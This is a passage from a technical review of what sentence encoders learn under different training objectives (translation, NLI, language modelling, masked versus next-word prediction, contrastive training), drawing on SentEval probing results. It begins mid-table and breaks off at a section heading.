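| Next sentence | 35.7 | 66.0 | 44.6 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 80.6 | 73.6 |
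| English–French | 58.3 | 80.1 | 51.7 | 81.9 | 73.7 | 89.1 | 73.2 |
| Reconstruction | 17.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 74.9 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 73.4 |
| Parsing | 10.3 | 93.3 | 63.8 | 89.6 | 82.1 | 95.1 | 73.2 |

The translation scores mostly fit what the task requires. To turn "He lit the old lanterns" into French, the decoder has to produce a plural article, adjective and noun ("les vieilles lanternes"), so it needs the object's number from the vector. The exact English word matters less. "Begin" and "start" can both become "commencer", so an encoder can represent them similarly with little harm to the translation.

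The target language made almost no difference for this encoder. On every probing task, the French, German and Finnish versions scored within 2.3 points of each other, although BLEU was 27.0 for French and only 14.7 for Finnish. BLEU isn't really comparable across languages, so that gap doesn't measure how much less the Finnish version learned. The ConvNet was less consistent. Its French version had the highest BLEU of the three but the lowest score on word content.

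In parsing, the target contains tags instead of words. For "Dikoya is a village in Sri Lanka.", the decoder has to produce a proper noun tag, then a present-tense verb tag, and so on. The encoder needs to record that "Dikoya" is a name, but not which name. Since every word gets a tag, the decoder also has to produce the right number of tags, which explains the high score on length.

Some of the parsing encoder's success is probably an artefact, because it learned from the same parser that supplied the labels for five of the probing tasks. It scored 95.1 on object number, well above the bound of 86.5 set by errors in the labels. But exceeding that bound doesn't prove there is an artefact, since the translation encoder also exceeded it, at 89.1, without being trained on parse trees. Bigram shift is better evidence that some of the success is real, because its labels don't come from the parser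 and the parsing encoder still beat the French one by more than eight points.

So a vector can contain a lot about a sentence's grammar and little about its words. Current language models also partly separate grammar from meaning. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that meaning is clearest in the middle layers, while grammar stays prominent across more layers. Removing the grammatical component also affected measurements of meaning, so the separation is incomplete.

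Next-sentence training produced the lowest score on length and a low score on word content. This is plausible because the next sentence in a novel depends much more on what is happening in the scene than on how many words the current sentence has.

### Where did the words go in reconstruction?

A network trained to reconstruct every word of its input sentence scored a surprisingly low 17.5 on word content, while a plain average of the same input vectors scored 91.6. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the vector may still contain the words, but in a complex form that is hard to extract with their linear probe.

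A code that depends on word position would have this effect. Suppose "lantern" contributes (1, 0) to the sentence vector when it is the first word, and each later position turns the contribution by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A decoder that tracks its position can undo the turn, but a linear probe can't, because the four possible contributions to its score, $w \cdot x$, add up to zero. In at least one position, "lantern" would therefore score no higher than no word at all. The 2018 encoder may work differently, but a code like this could also explain why words were easier to read after translation training. A translation often has a different word order, so a code tied to the English positions would be harder for the decoder to use.

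The training text may have contributed. The 1,000 words in the probing task come from books, and many are probably rare in parliamentary speeches, so the encoder seldom had to reproduce them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the translation encoders were trained on the same speeches and scored between 56 and 58.

Later work with a much larger network supports the idea that training on reconstruction makes the vector store the exact wording. In *SONAR*, Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023) started from an existing translation model and trained an encoder and decoder for 200 languages, connected by a single vector. When they trained only on translation, the decoder reproduced the input sentence with a BLEU score of 28.6. Adding reconstruction raised the score to 94.6.

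The same change made the vectors much worse at matching sentences across languages. Duquenne and colleagues tested whether the English sentence closest to a foreign one was its translation, with candidates that included near-copies with, for example, a different name or number. The error rate rose from 19.6% to 65.7%. Translation into English also got worse, from 33.2 to 17.6 BLEU. The vectors seemed to contain so much about the wording that translations of the same sentence no longer ended up close together. The final SONAR encoder was trained to reconstruct sentences from deliberately damaged versions, with a weight of only 0.01, alongside a loss that pulls translations together. *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025), for example, still uses this encoder.

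### How can an untrained encoder do so well?

With max pooling, the NLI-trained BiLSTM scored below the untrained one on all ten probing tasks. The gap was under two points on five tasks and largest on odd man out, at 11.2 points. The trained model also scored lower on all ten tasks when the probe was logistic regression, so the type of probe doesn't explain the result.

This is a good reason not to attribute a property to NLI training just because a probe finds it in this encoder's vectors. The training still helped on downstream tasks, improving ten of eleven scores and leaving the other unchanged. The effect on probing also doesn't hold for every encoder, since the same training raised six of the ten probing scores for the last-state BiLSTM and nine for the ConvNet.

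An untrained encoder also starts with information about words, because it receives pretrained word vectors, which it combines with random weights. With max pooling over a 20-word sentence, each word supplies on average about 26 of the sentence vector's 512 entries, which may be enough to identify the word.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested this kind of encoder more thoroughly. They multiplied each 300-dimensional word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, and then pooled the resulting vectors. This scored 97.1 on word content, compared with 87.5 for pooling the original word vectors. Larger vectors can therefore raise the score without training the encoder, so comparing released models of different sizes is risky.

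They also compared a random BiLSTM with InferSent, using max pooling, 4,096 dimensions and the same GloVe word vectors for both. NLI training improved scores on nine of the ten tasks by between 0.2 and 7.8 points, whereas the earlier experiment had shown losses on those nine. On word content, InferSent again scored slightly lower, with 93.5 against 94.1 for the random encoder.

The two studies' results differ most on odd man out. Wieting and Kiela's random BiLSTM scored 49.7, which is chance level, while Conneau and colleagues' scored 73.3 in 2018. Their result puzzled them because word positions shouldn't help when the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence, and the encoder's errors looked arbitrary. In a comparison with human judgments, the probe classified 83% of the sentences as modified when only 52% were. At least 31% of its answers were therefore wrong, so its accuracy on those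 sentences was at most 69%, lower than on the full test set.

A software artefact could be involved. Programs usually process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros. If max pooling includes the padding, it replaces negative entries with zero, so a sentence's vector depends on which other sentences are in the batch. Wieting and Kiela found that this affected 23% of the vectors in one set of film reviews, and 91% of those belonged to positive reviews, so a classifier could use the zeros to predict sentiment.

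They checked this only on downstream tasks, so applying it to odd man out is a guess, but the scores are consistent with it. Seven of the eight max-pooling BiLSTMs scored between 73.2 and 73.6, regardless of training, and so did several ConvNets. No version of the last-state BiLSTM scored above 55.6. The released InferSent model scored 55.8 when Perone and colleagues tested it, and averaged BERT vectors scored 66.8 in *SBERT-WK*. It seems unlikely that a small random network is really better than BERT at detecting a word that doesn't belong.

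If padding did affect these vectors, other scores may also be too high. Wieting and Kiela's random BiLSTM scored 35.6 on tree depth and 55.2 on bigram shift, far below the 46.2 and 70.6 reported in 2018. The main finding about translation doesn't depend on max pooling. With the last-state BiLSTM, training on French translation raised the score for tree depth from 28.5 to 42.4, for bigram shift from 49.8 to 62.3, and for object number from 74.7 to 89.5.

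### Does NLI training preserve words or lose them?

Conneau and colleagues concluded that NLI training preserves information about words better than translation training does. In 2022, Tsukagoshi and colleagues concluded that SBERT, which also learns from NLI, contains less information about words than plain BERT. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because they are based on comparisons with different baselines, and the first also depends on the encoder.

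The word content scores from 2018 show how much it depends on the encoder:

| Training | BiLSTM, last state | BiLSTM, max pooling | Gated ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.8 | 88.8 | 17.1 |
| NLI | 47.3 | 87.3 | 29.2 |
| English–French | 55.6 | 58.3 | 41.3 |
| English–German | 53.1 | 56.0 | 49.0 |
| English–Finnish | 52.6 | 58.3 | 51.5 |

NLI training scores at least 29 points higher than translation with the max-pooling BiLSTM, but lower with the other two encoders. Max pooling alone can't be the reason, because the ConvNet uses it too. All three encoders were about equally good at NLI, with test accuracies between 83.5% and 85.3%, so an encoder can evidently learn NLI well whether or not a linear probe can read the words from its vectors.

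NLI training may change word content less than translation training does. It changed the score by between 1.5 and 12 points, while French translation changed it by between 12 and 31. The encoders all scored between 41 and 58 after translation training, wherever they had started, but after NLI training the encoder that started highest was still far ahead.

Three encoders are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A classifier using the untrained max-pooling BiLSTM's vectors got 80.8% on the SICK entailment task, compared with 84.5% after NLI training. The untrained vectors were already quite good for judging entailment, so training had little to change. A decoder that has to generate a whole sentence from one vector probably needs training to reorganise the vectors more thoroughly.

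BERT also starts with a high word-content score. In Wang and Kuo's tests for *SBERT-WK*, the score fell from 61.1 with averaged BERT vectors to 58.9 with SBERT. So NLI training slightly lowers word content when the starting score is high, both in the max-pooling BiLSTM and in BERT. The 2018 study calls this preservation because translation lowered the same BiLSTM's score by about 30 points. The 2022 study calls it a loss because it compares SBERT with the original BERT and with DefSent, whose score stayed level.

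The choice between an untrained and a pretrained baseline also matters a great deal. In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) replaced all of BERT's weights, including its word vectors, with random numbers and probed the vector of the marker at the start of the input. In the last layer, the trained model scored 49.1 on word content and the random one about 0.1. Measured against random BERT, SBERT would seem to have gained a lot of word information, but nearly all of it would come from pretraining. The random BiLSTM used fastText word vectors, so the two "untrained" encoders aren't comparable.

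In Wang and Kuo's tests, SBERT scored lower than averaged BERT vectors on all ten probing tasks. Word content fell by only 2.2 points, while top constituents fell from 73.7 to 61.5 and bigram shift from 88.8 to 77.9. Their probe may understate the loss of words, because it had to choose among 1,000 words through a hidden layer of only 50 units. InferSent scored 89.7 on word content with this probe, but 95.2 with the logistic regression Perone and colleagues used. Entailment training seems to have made grammar harder to read from BERT's averaged vectors, at least as much as it did words.

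Architecture affects probing results even among max-pooling BiLSTMs trained on NLI. Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann (2018) arranged several of these BiLSTMs in a hierarchy, and the resulting vectors scored higher than InferSent's on eight of the ten probing tasks.

### What changes during training

Conneau and colleagues also trained the max-pooling BiLSTM on translation and on next-sentence prediction, and ran the probes after each pass over the training data. During translation training, most probing scores levelled off early, although BLEU kept rising. The score for odd man out hardly changed, the score for word content kept rising, and the score for sentence length fell.

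The word content curve rose throughout French training but ended at 58.3, well below the untrained encoder's 88.8. The first pass must therefore have made the words much harder to recover from the vector, and later passes only partly reversed this. The sentence length curve fell but ended at 80.1, still above the untrained encoder's 73.3, so training must first have made length easier to recover and then gradually harder.

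The early plateau suggests that a better translation system won't necessarily have more informative vectors. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (2018) compares translation models that combine attention with a single representation of the whole sentence, and finds that those with higher BLEU generally captured meaning less well.

Conneau and colleagues interpret the falling length score as a sign that an encoder forgets superficial properties as it captures deeper ones. Jawahar and colleagues' tests of BERT partly support this. The last layer scored 69.5 on length, 21.4 points lower than with random weights, while the trained model did far better on most other tasks. In the first five layers, however, training slightly improved the length score.

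Perone and colleagues found a similar difference between layers in ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. Vectors from all its layers, averaged over the words, scored 89.0 on length, compared with 78.2 for the top layer alone. Using all layers also gave better scores on the other nine probing tasks except odd man out, so the vectors could represent grammar well without losing information about length.

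## Does language modelling teach an encoder more than other objectives?

In controlled comparisons from 2018 and 2019, language modelling taught encoders more about grammar than translation did, but the difference was small and depended on what the probes tested. In a 2022 experiment with BERT, training objectives that seem to have little to do with language produced similar probing scores.

### Language modelling against translation

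In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained recurrent encoders on language modelling, English-to-German translation, next-sentence generation and reconstruction. They used text from the same source and nearly the same architecture for each task. They varied the amount of text from 1 million to 63 million sentences, except for translation, which stopped at 5 million.

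They probed the vector of each word, not of the whole sentence. The harder of their two tests was supertagging, in which a label describes how a word combines with its neighbours. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" records that it takes a noun phrase on its right and a subject on its left. There are 1,327 such labels. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the best layer of each encoder:

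| Training | 1M sentences, all probe data | Most sentences, all probe data | 1M sentences, 1% of probe data | Most sentences, 1% of probe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, both directions | 92.5 | 93.1 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
| Translation | 91.4 | 92.2 | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| Next sentence | 84.4 | 90.3 | 67.9 | 78.4 |
| Reconstruction | 84.0 | 83.2 | 69.4 | 68.6 |
| Language model, left to right only | 83.5 | 84.9 | 74.3 | 76.2 |
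| Untrained | 85.4 | – | 62.0 | – |

The bidirectional language model trained on 1 million sentences slightly outscored the translation encoder trained on 5 million. When both were trained on 5 million, their scores differed by only 0.4 points. Next-sentence training gained the most from extra text and was still improving at 63 million sentences, so its poor result at 1 million is partly due to a lack of data.

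Reading direction mattered much more than the choice between language modelling and translation. A left-to-right model computes the vector for "running" before it reaches "the office", so that vector can't encode the words that follow. The left-to-right model scored about eight points below the bidirectional model, and also below the untrained encoder, which reads in both directions.

The untrained encoder scores well only when the probe has plenty of labelled examples. With 1% of the examples, its score fell by more than 23 points, to about the level of a program that gives each word its most common tag (62.3). Zhang and Bowman suspected that with enough examples, the probe memorises which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained another probe to identify neighbouring words, and it did better with the untrained encoder's vectors than with those of any trained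 encoder. Training had made it easier to recover the neighbours' grammatical role but harder to recover which words they were.

Zhang and Bowman point out that language modelling, like supertagging, applies a loss at every word. A translation encoder gets its error signal only through the decoder. This difference could explain language modelling's advantage on word-level tests, but it also means the result may not carry over to a pooled sentence vector.

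Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) provide cleaner evidence that it matters where the loss applies in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. They trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as turning a statement into a question. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" The training examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions only for new sentences such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move".

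The loss for one example of 21 tokens, $s_1$ to $s_{21}$, is

$$L = -\sum_{i=k}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

Ordinary language modelling starts at $k = 1$, so the network also has to predict the statement. In a variant called prefix language modelling, $k = 12$, so the loss covers only the question. Of the five objectives that Ahuja and colleagues tried, only ordinary language modelling consistently led networks to learn the rule based on sentence structure. Prefix language modelling used the same type of network and the same examples, so the loss on the statement is a likely cause of the difference. However, the data were artificial, and they tested the networks' output, not their vectors.

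### Seven objectives and nine tests of function words

Function words, such as "not", "but", "below" and "who", contribute more to a sentence's structure than to its topic. *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2019) compared seven pretraining tasks on 3,544 examples labelled by people. Every encoder was a two-layer recurrent network on top of the same pretrained word vectors.

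Four of the nine tests ask whether a sentence, or a division of text into sentences, is acceptable. "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh", for example, is odd because "but" needs a contrast. The other five ask whether one sentence entails another after a change to a function word. The results, in per cent, are:

| Test | Untrained | Super-tags | Connectives | NLI | Images | Next sentence | Translation | Language model |
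|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training examples* | *0* | *38K* | *151K* | *393K* | *592K* | *4M* | *3.4M* | *30.3M* |
| Question words | 51 | 63 | 53 | 55 | 52 | 54 | 55 | 67 |
| Articles | 59 | 66 | 60 | 61 | 62 | 59 | 61 | 72 |
| Conjunctions | 53 | 61 | 63 | 68 | 55 | 57 | 59 | 63 |
| Sentence boundaries | 51 | 82 | 59 | 62 | 70 | 61 | 68 | 71 |
| Negation | 55 | 50 | 56 | 59 | 49 | 50 | 55 | 53 |
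| Prepositions | 46 | 45 | 47 | 50 | 41 | 42 | 47 | 45 |
| Quantifiers | 62 | 58 | 61 | 65 | 60 | 54 | 61 | 60 |
| Spatial words | 54 | 45 | 55 | 62 | 40 | 40 | 55 | 54 |
| Comparatives | 48 | 48 | 55 | 53 | 54 | 45 | 56 | 55 |
| All examples | 54 | 60 | 57 | 60 | 55 | 54 | 58 | 62 |

("Connectives" means predicting the word that joins two clauses, such as "because". "Images" means matching captions with pictures.)

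Language modelling has the best overall score, but no objective scores best on every test. The overall scores match an average in which larger tests count for more. If all nine tests counted equally, language modelling would lead NLI by only about half a point (60.0 to 59.4). Kim and colleagues treat language modelling, supertagging and NLI as comparable, because the scores of five untrained encoders with different random weights varied by about one point.

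The lead comes entirely from the four acceptability tests, where language modelling averages 68%. That is about 15 points above the untrained encoder and level with supertagging, which had only 38,000 training sentences. On the five entailment tests, the language model and the untrained encoder both average 53%. A language model learns which words are likely in a given place, so it should be good at detecting an odd "but" or "who". The entailment tests require knowing what the word implies, and language modelling seems to have added nothing there that the classifier could use.

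NLI training does best on four of those five tests, but the tests favoured it. To run them, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on MultiNLI for every encoder, and the NLI encoder had already learned the same task from the same data. The classifier was also powerful, with its own recurrent layer and attention between the two sentences. It reached 73.8% on MultiNLI with the untrained encoder, 75.6% with the NLI encoder and 72.6% with the language model. Most of the accuracy evidently came from the classifier, so these tests aren't very sensitive to what the encoder learned.

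The result on negation is still fairly convincing, because the gain was specific to explicit negation. NLI training raised accuracy from 43% to 53% on examples with an explicit "not", and no other pretrained encoder got above 42%, apart from BERT, which Kim and colleagues tested separately. The NLI encoder and the untrained one both scored 65% when the negation came from an antonym, such as "dirty" for "clean". Crowd workers often write a contradiction by adding "not", so tracking the word directly helps an encoder with NLI.

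The differences in data are a more serious problem for the comparison. Language modelling used 77 times as many examples as NLI and nearly 800 times as many as supertagging. More data didn't guarantee a better score, as next-sentence training with 4 million examples shows, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the amount or type of text.

### Does the target have to make linguistic sense?

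Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, kept the text fixed and changed only what BERT had to predict. All their models learned from the same books and Wikipedia articles, 2.7 billion tokens in total. The five objectives were:

- predicting a hidden word, as in ordinary BERT;
- detecting altered words, after replacing some with random words and others with words from elsewhere in the text;
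- predicting only the first character of a hidden word;
- adding up the numeric codes of a hidden word's characters and predicting the remainder after division by 5;
- predicting a random label from 0 to 4 for each hidden word.

They classed the first two as linguistically motivated and the other three as not. They ran nine of the ten SentEval probing tasks on the vector of the start-of-input marker and kept the best layer for each task. These are the results for BERT-base. The untrained scores come from Jawahar and colleagues, and the last row is a plain average.

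| Task | Hidden word | Altered words | First character | Character sum | Random label | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 96.0 | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Tree depth | 41.5 | 45.2 | 43.4 | 43.3 | 39.6 | 29.8 |
| Top constituents | 76.9 | 83.6 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 55.2 |
| Bigram shift | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| Tense | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 | 63.8 |
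| Subject number | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Object number | 83.8 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| Odd man out | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Coordination inversion | 65.5 | 69.2 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 50.3 |
| Average | 76.4 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 67.3 | 58.2 |

Predicting a word's first character works as well on average as predicting the whole word. Alajrami and Aletras conclude that training data and model size may matter more than the objective. The averages for the first four objectives support this, but BERT-base scores nine points lower with random labels.

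The first-character and character-sum objectives are less strange than they look, however. If $f(w)$ is the label of word $w$, the best possible prediction for label $c$ is

$$p(c \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{w:\, f(w) = c} p(w \mid \text{context}).$$

In "The dog ___ loudly", the hidden word is probably "barked" or "growled", so its first letter is probably "b" or "g". To predict the letter well, the encoder has to identify which words fit, and grammar helps with that. The first letter gives less information per example than the whole word, but much of the same knowledge helps predict it.

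When the target is the character sum, "dog" and "dogs" have the same label, because the code for "s" is 115, a multiple of 5. An encoder trained on this target never has to tell the two apart when predicting a hidden word, yet it got the highest score on subject number, 89.1. The subject's number still helps it predict the labels of other words, such as "is" and "are", which have different labels and depend on the subject.

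This reasoning can't explain the random-label models' scores. If the labels are truly random, an encoder can do no better than give each of the five a probability of 20%, whatever the sentence. Yet in two smaller versions of BERT, the random-label models averaged only 1.9 points (eight layers) and 1.5 points (four layers) below the hidden-word models. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the models mainly learn which words occur together, but it's unclear how random labels would teach even that. They include no untrained baseline for the smaller models, so some of those scores may not come from training.

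### Why the differences may look smaller than they are

All five BERT models used the same text and architecture, so their similar scores are partly expected. The architecture alone doesn't produce these scores in BERT-base, since the untrained version averages 58.2, about 18 points below the version trained to predict hidden words.

The short training may also have limited the differences between objectives, which could diverge with more training. A fully trained BERT scored 78.7 on coordination inversion when Jawahar and colleagues probed it, while the hidden-word model here scored 65.5. That gap is more than three times the spread among the first four objectives, though BERT was also trained to judge whether one passage follows another, which may have helped it with the order of clauses.

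Alajrami and Aletras used 100,000 labelled sentences for each probe, and Zhang and Bowman's results show that large amounts of probe data can hide differences between encoders. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, the bidirectional language model beat the untrained encoder by 7 points on supertags when the probe had all its training data, and by 21 points when it had 1%. Taking scores from each model's best layer also makes them more alike, because a property can move to another layer without affecting the result. Alajrami and Aletras also left out one SentEval task, word content, on which training signals had differed most in earlier comparisons.

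The same models differed more clearly when fine-tuned on practical tasks. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, BERT-base averaged 79.8 when pretrained with either the hidden-word or the altered-word objective, 76.7 with first characters, 75.2 with character sums and 56.4 with random labels. The hidden-word and first-character models had tied on the probing average, so the probes did not detect some difference that affects performance on practical tasks.

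### Hidden words or the next word?

Most large language models now learn by predicting the next word, while BERT-type encoders learn by predicting hidden words. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) built pairs of models, called Ettin, to compare the two. Each pair has one model of each kind, with the same size, training text and general recipe. The models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens.

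The hidden-word models were better at classification and retrieval, while the next-word models were better at generating text. On MultiNLI, a hidden-word model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, compared with 88.2 for a next-word model with 400 million. These are task results after fine-tuning, not probing scores. The models in each pair differ in attention as well as objective, since only the hidden-word models read in both directions.

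Weller and colleagues trained their next-word models to predict hidden words for another 50 billion tokens. This improved retrieval, but the models still trailed those trained on hidden words from the start. At 400 million parameters, the converted model scored 41.4 on retrieval and the original hidden-word model scored 42.2. The extra training did little for classification.

In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) got more favourable results from switching objectives during training. They trained 38 models and found that hidden-word prediction generally gave better results on sentence classification and question answering, while next-word prediction did as well or better at labelling individual words. Next-word models learned faster at first. For the same total amount of training, starting with next-word prediction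 and then switching to hidden-word prediction beat using hidden-word prediction throughout.

The relative length of the added training helps reconcile the two findings. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues added up to about 52 billion tokens of hidden-word training to models trained on 100 billion, an increase of up to about half. Weller and colleagues added about the same number to models trained on 2 trillion, an increase of 2.5%. They also suggest that next-word prediction has an early advantage because its loss covers every token, whereas their hidden-word loss covered 30% or less. That advantage should matter less with enough text.

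Tests of grammar don't give a consistent winner either. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) is one of the few studies to use the Ettin pairs this way. In one group of its tests, the hidden-word model scores 93.3 and the next-word model 84.4 at 400 million parameters, but at 1 billion they score 71.9 and 92.2, so the result of a single-size comparison would depend on the size chosen.

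Such comparisons are still rare. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on what transformers learn about syntax, and only 13% of them tested both kinds of model. Models that read in both directions tended to do better on BLiMP, a test that pairs sentences like "Many girls insulted themselves" with ungrammatical versions. But most of those models also differ in training text and other details, so this is weak evidence about the objective.

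### Which properties depend on the objective?

Encoders capture tense and number under almost any objective that involves predicting something about words. Across the first four objectives for BERT-base, scores on tense, subject number and object number differ by less than three points. Averaged word vectors already do well on these tasks. Sentence length depends on the objective even less, since untrained BERT scores 92.5 on it.

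Word order and the fit between words depend more on the objective. The scores of Alajrami and Aletras's models on bigram shift and odd man out show this at all three sizes:

| Task and model | Hidden word | Altered words | First character | Character sum | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram shift, base | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Bigram shift, medium | 80.8 | 84.6 | 80.3 | 80.0 | 74.2 |
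| Bigram shift, small | 78.3 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| Odd man out, base | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Odd man out, medium | 56.1 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| Odd man out, small | 55.9 | 54.9 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 50.7 |

Bigram shift and odd man out are the only tasks in the set for which the objectives rank in the same order at every size, though some of the gaps are within the noise. Averaged word vectors also score near chance on both tasks. Training to detect altered words gives the best scores on bigram shift, which makes sense because that objective includes spotting words in the wrong place. Training to predict the exact hidden word gives the best scores on odd man out, where the probe has to notice a word that doesn't quite fit.

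Information about exact words also seems to depend on the objective. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) compares an encoder trained to predict hidden words with one trained to predict both hidden words and the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes for hidden stretches of text. Both encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same Wikipedia text. With attention-based pooling, the second encoder scored about 6 to 9 points lower on probes for word information across five datasets, while scores on the datasets' own labels differed by less than one point. Predicting vectors puts less pressure on an encoder to record which word occurred, because words with similar vectors are nearly interchangeable as targets.

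Both encoders were weak, with about 68% on film-review sentiment, where averaged vectors from ordinary BERT get 86%. The combined loss also has a quirk. It is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{vector}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{word}},$$

and training adjusts $\lambda$ along with the encoder. The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $L_{\text{vector}} - L_{\text{word}}$, so training shifts weight towards whichever loss is smaller. The vector loss can't exceed 2, while the word loss starts at about 10 for a vocabulary of 30,522. Training therefore gradually reduces the weight on exact words, at least early on, and the second encoder may have retained less word information simply because it got less practice at predicting words.

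## What does training for similarity or retrieval add and remove?

Most current embedding models finish with contrastive training, which makes the vectors of matched texts more similar and those of unmatched texts less similar. This stage can raise a language model's similarity scores by 20 to 40 points and hide the effects of earlier differences in training. It is much less clear whether contrastive training removes linguistic information, because a property can lose nearly all its influence on cosine similarity and still be easy to recover with a probe.

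### One match among several candidates

The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, treats training as a multiple-choice question. The encoder produces a vector $u$ for one text, the anchor, a vector $v_0$ for its match, the positive, and vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$ for unmatched texts, the negatives. The loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(u, v_0)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=0}^{k} e^{\cos(u, v_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive number called the temperature. The fraction is the probability $p_0$ of picking the positive from the list. The negatives are usually the other texts in the same training batch, so they cost almost nothing extra to compute.

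Suppose the anchor "The dog sleeps" is at (2, 2) and its positive, "A puppy naps", is at (3, 1). The negatives are "The dog is awake" at (1, 7) and a sentence about taxes at (2, −2). Their cosines with the anchor are 0.894 for the positive and 0.8 and 0 for the negatives. With a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.43, 0.39 and 0.18, and the loss is 0.84. With a temperature of 0.05, the exponents become 17.9, 16 and 0. The probabilities become 0.87, 0.13 and nearly 0, and the loss falls to 0.14.

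The temperature also determines which negatives matter. If all vectors have length 1, the gradient at the anchor is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_{j=0}^{k} p_j v_j - v_0\right).$$

This is the same "weighted average minus target" as in definition training, with candidate texts in place of vocabulary words. Each negative pushes the anchor away in proportion to its probability. At a temperature of 1, "The dog is awake" pushes about twice as hard as the sentence about taxes. At 0.05, it pushes almost nine million times as hard, so nearly all of the push comes from the closest negatives.

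### What the choice of pairs suppresses

To see what the loss should do to a particular property, suppose each vector has two parts. One part, $c$, is the same in matched texts. The other, $d$, varies freely between them, as tense might. The encoder scales the first part by $\gamma$ and the second by $\delta$. If we ignore the normalisation of lengths, the positive's lead over negative $j$ is

$$s_0 - s_j = \gamma^2 (c \cdot c_0 - c \cdot c_j) + \delta^2 (d \cdot d_0 - d \cdot d_j).$$

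Since $c_0 = c$, the first bracket is usually positive, and a larger $\gamma$ increases the positive example's lead over the negative. The second bracket averages zero and only adds noise, because the positive example's tense is no closer to the anchor's than a negative's is.

The noise raises the average loss because a fall in the lead adds more loss than an equal rise removes. With one negative and a temperature of 0.05, a steady lead of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.018. If the lead is 0 half the time and 0.4 the other half, its average is still 0.2, but the average loss is 0.347. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking $\delta$, so we should expect contrastive training to suppress what varies between matched texts and keep what separates them from the negatives. A property that all the candidates share, such as being in English, cancels out, so training doesn't directly reward encoding it.

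The two versions of SimCSE (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) show how much the choice of training pairs matters. The supervised version uses NLI triplets, each containing a sentence, a sentence it entails as the positive, and a sentence that contradicts it as an extra negative. For the caption about two dogs running through a field, the positive "There are animals outdoors" leaves out the number of animals, their species and the field, so training should give these details less weight. The contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", is also about animals, so the model can't identify the positive by topic alone.

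Cosine is the same in both directions, so this loss, unlike SBERT's, gives no reward for encoding which sentence entails the other.

Unsupervised SimCSE runs the same sentence through the encoder twice with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's values during training, so the two vectors differ slightly. Both copies have the same words, word order, tense and length, so the pairs don't push the encoder to suppress any of these properties. Each could help tell the sentence from others in the batch, but the loss doesn't require any particular one. If topic is enough to separate a sentence from random Wikipedia sentences, training puts little pressure on the encoder to make tense prominent.

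Retrieval training might match "Who wrote *Dracula*?" with a passage about Bram Stoker. The two share names and a topic but differ in length, sentence type and most of their words. A model can rule out random negatives by topic alone. Rejecting a harder negative, such as a passage about a *Dracula* film, requires information about what the question asks.

Training pairs can even penalise a model for treating sentences as similar because they share words. *IdioLink* (Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) built training examples around expressions such as "break the ice". If the query uses the expression figuratively, the positive has the same meaning, with or without the idiom, and the hard negatives use the same words literally.

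The choice of training pairs can make little practical difference, though. Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on positive pairs from three sources: NLI data, translations into German and back, and rewrites by a language model. The rewrites included metaphors and questions a reader might ask, so they often differed from the original in much more than wording. With the same prompt and last-token pooling, the scores on 21 clustering datasets were 52.2% for NLI, 52.2% for back-translation and 53.9% for rewrites, compared with 46.8% before contrastive training. These scores are from single runs. Clustering also depends heavily on topic, which all three kinds of pair mostly preserve, so it is a weak test of whether the encoders learned to ignore different things.

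### Removed, or only down-weighted?

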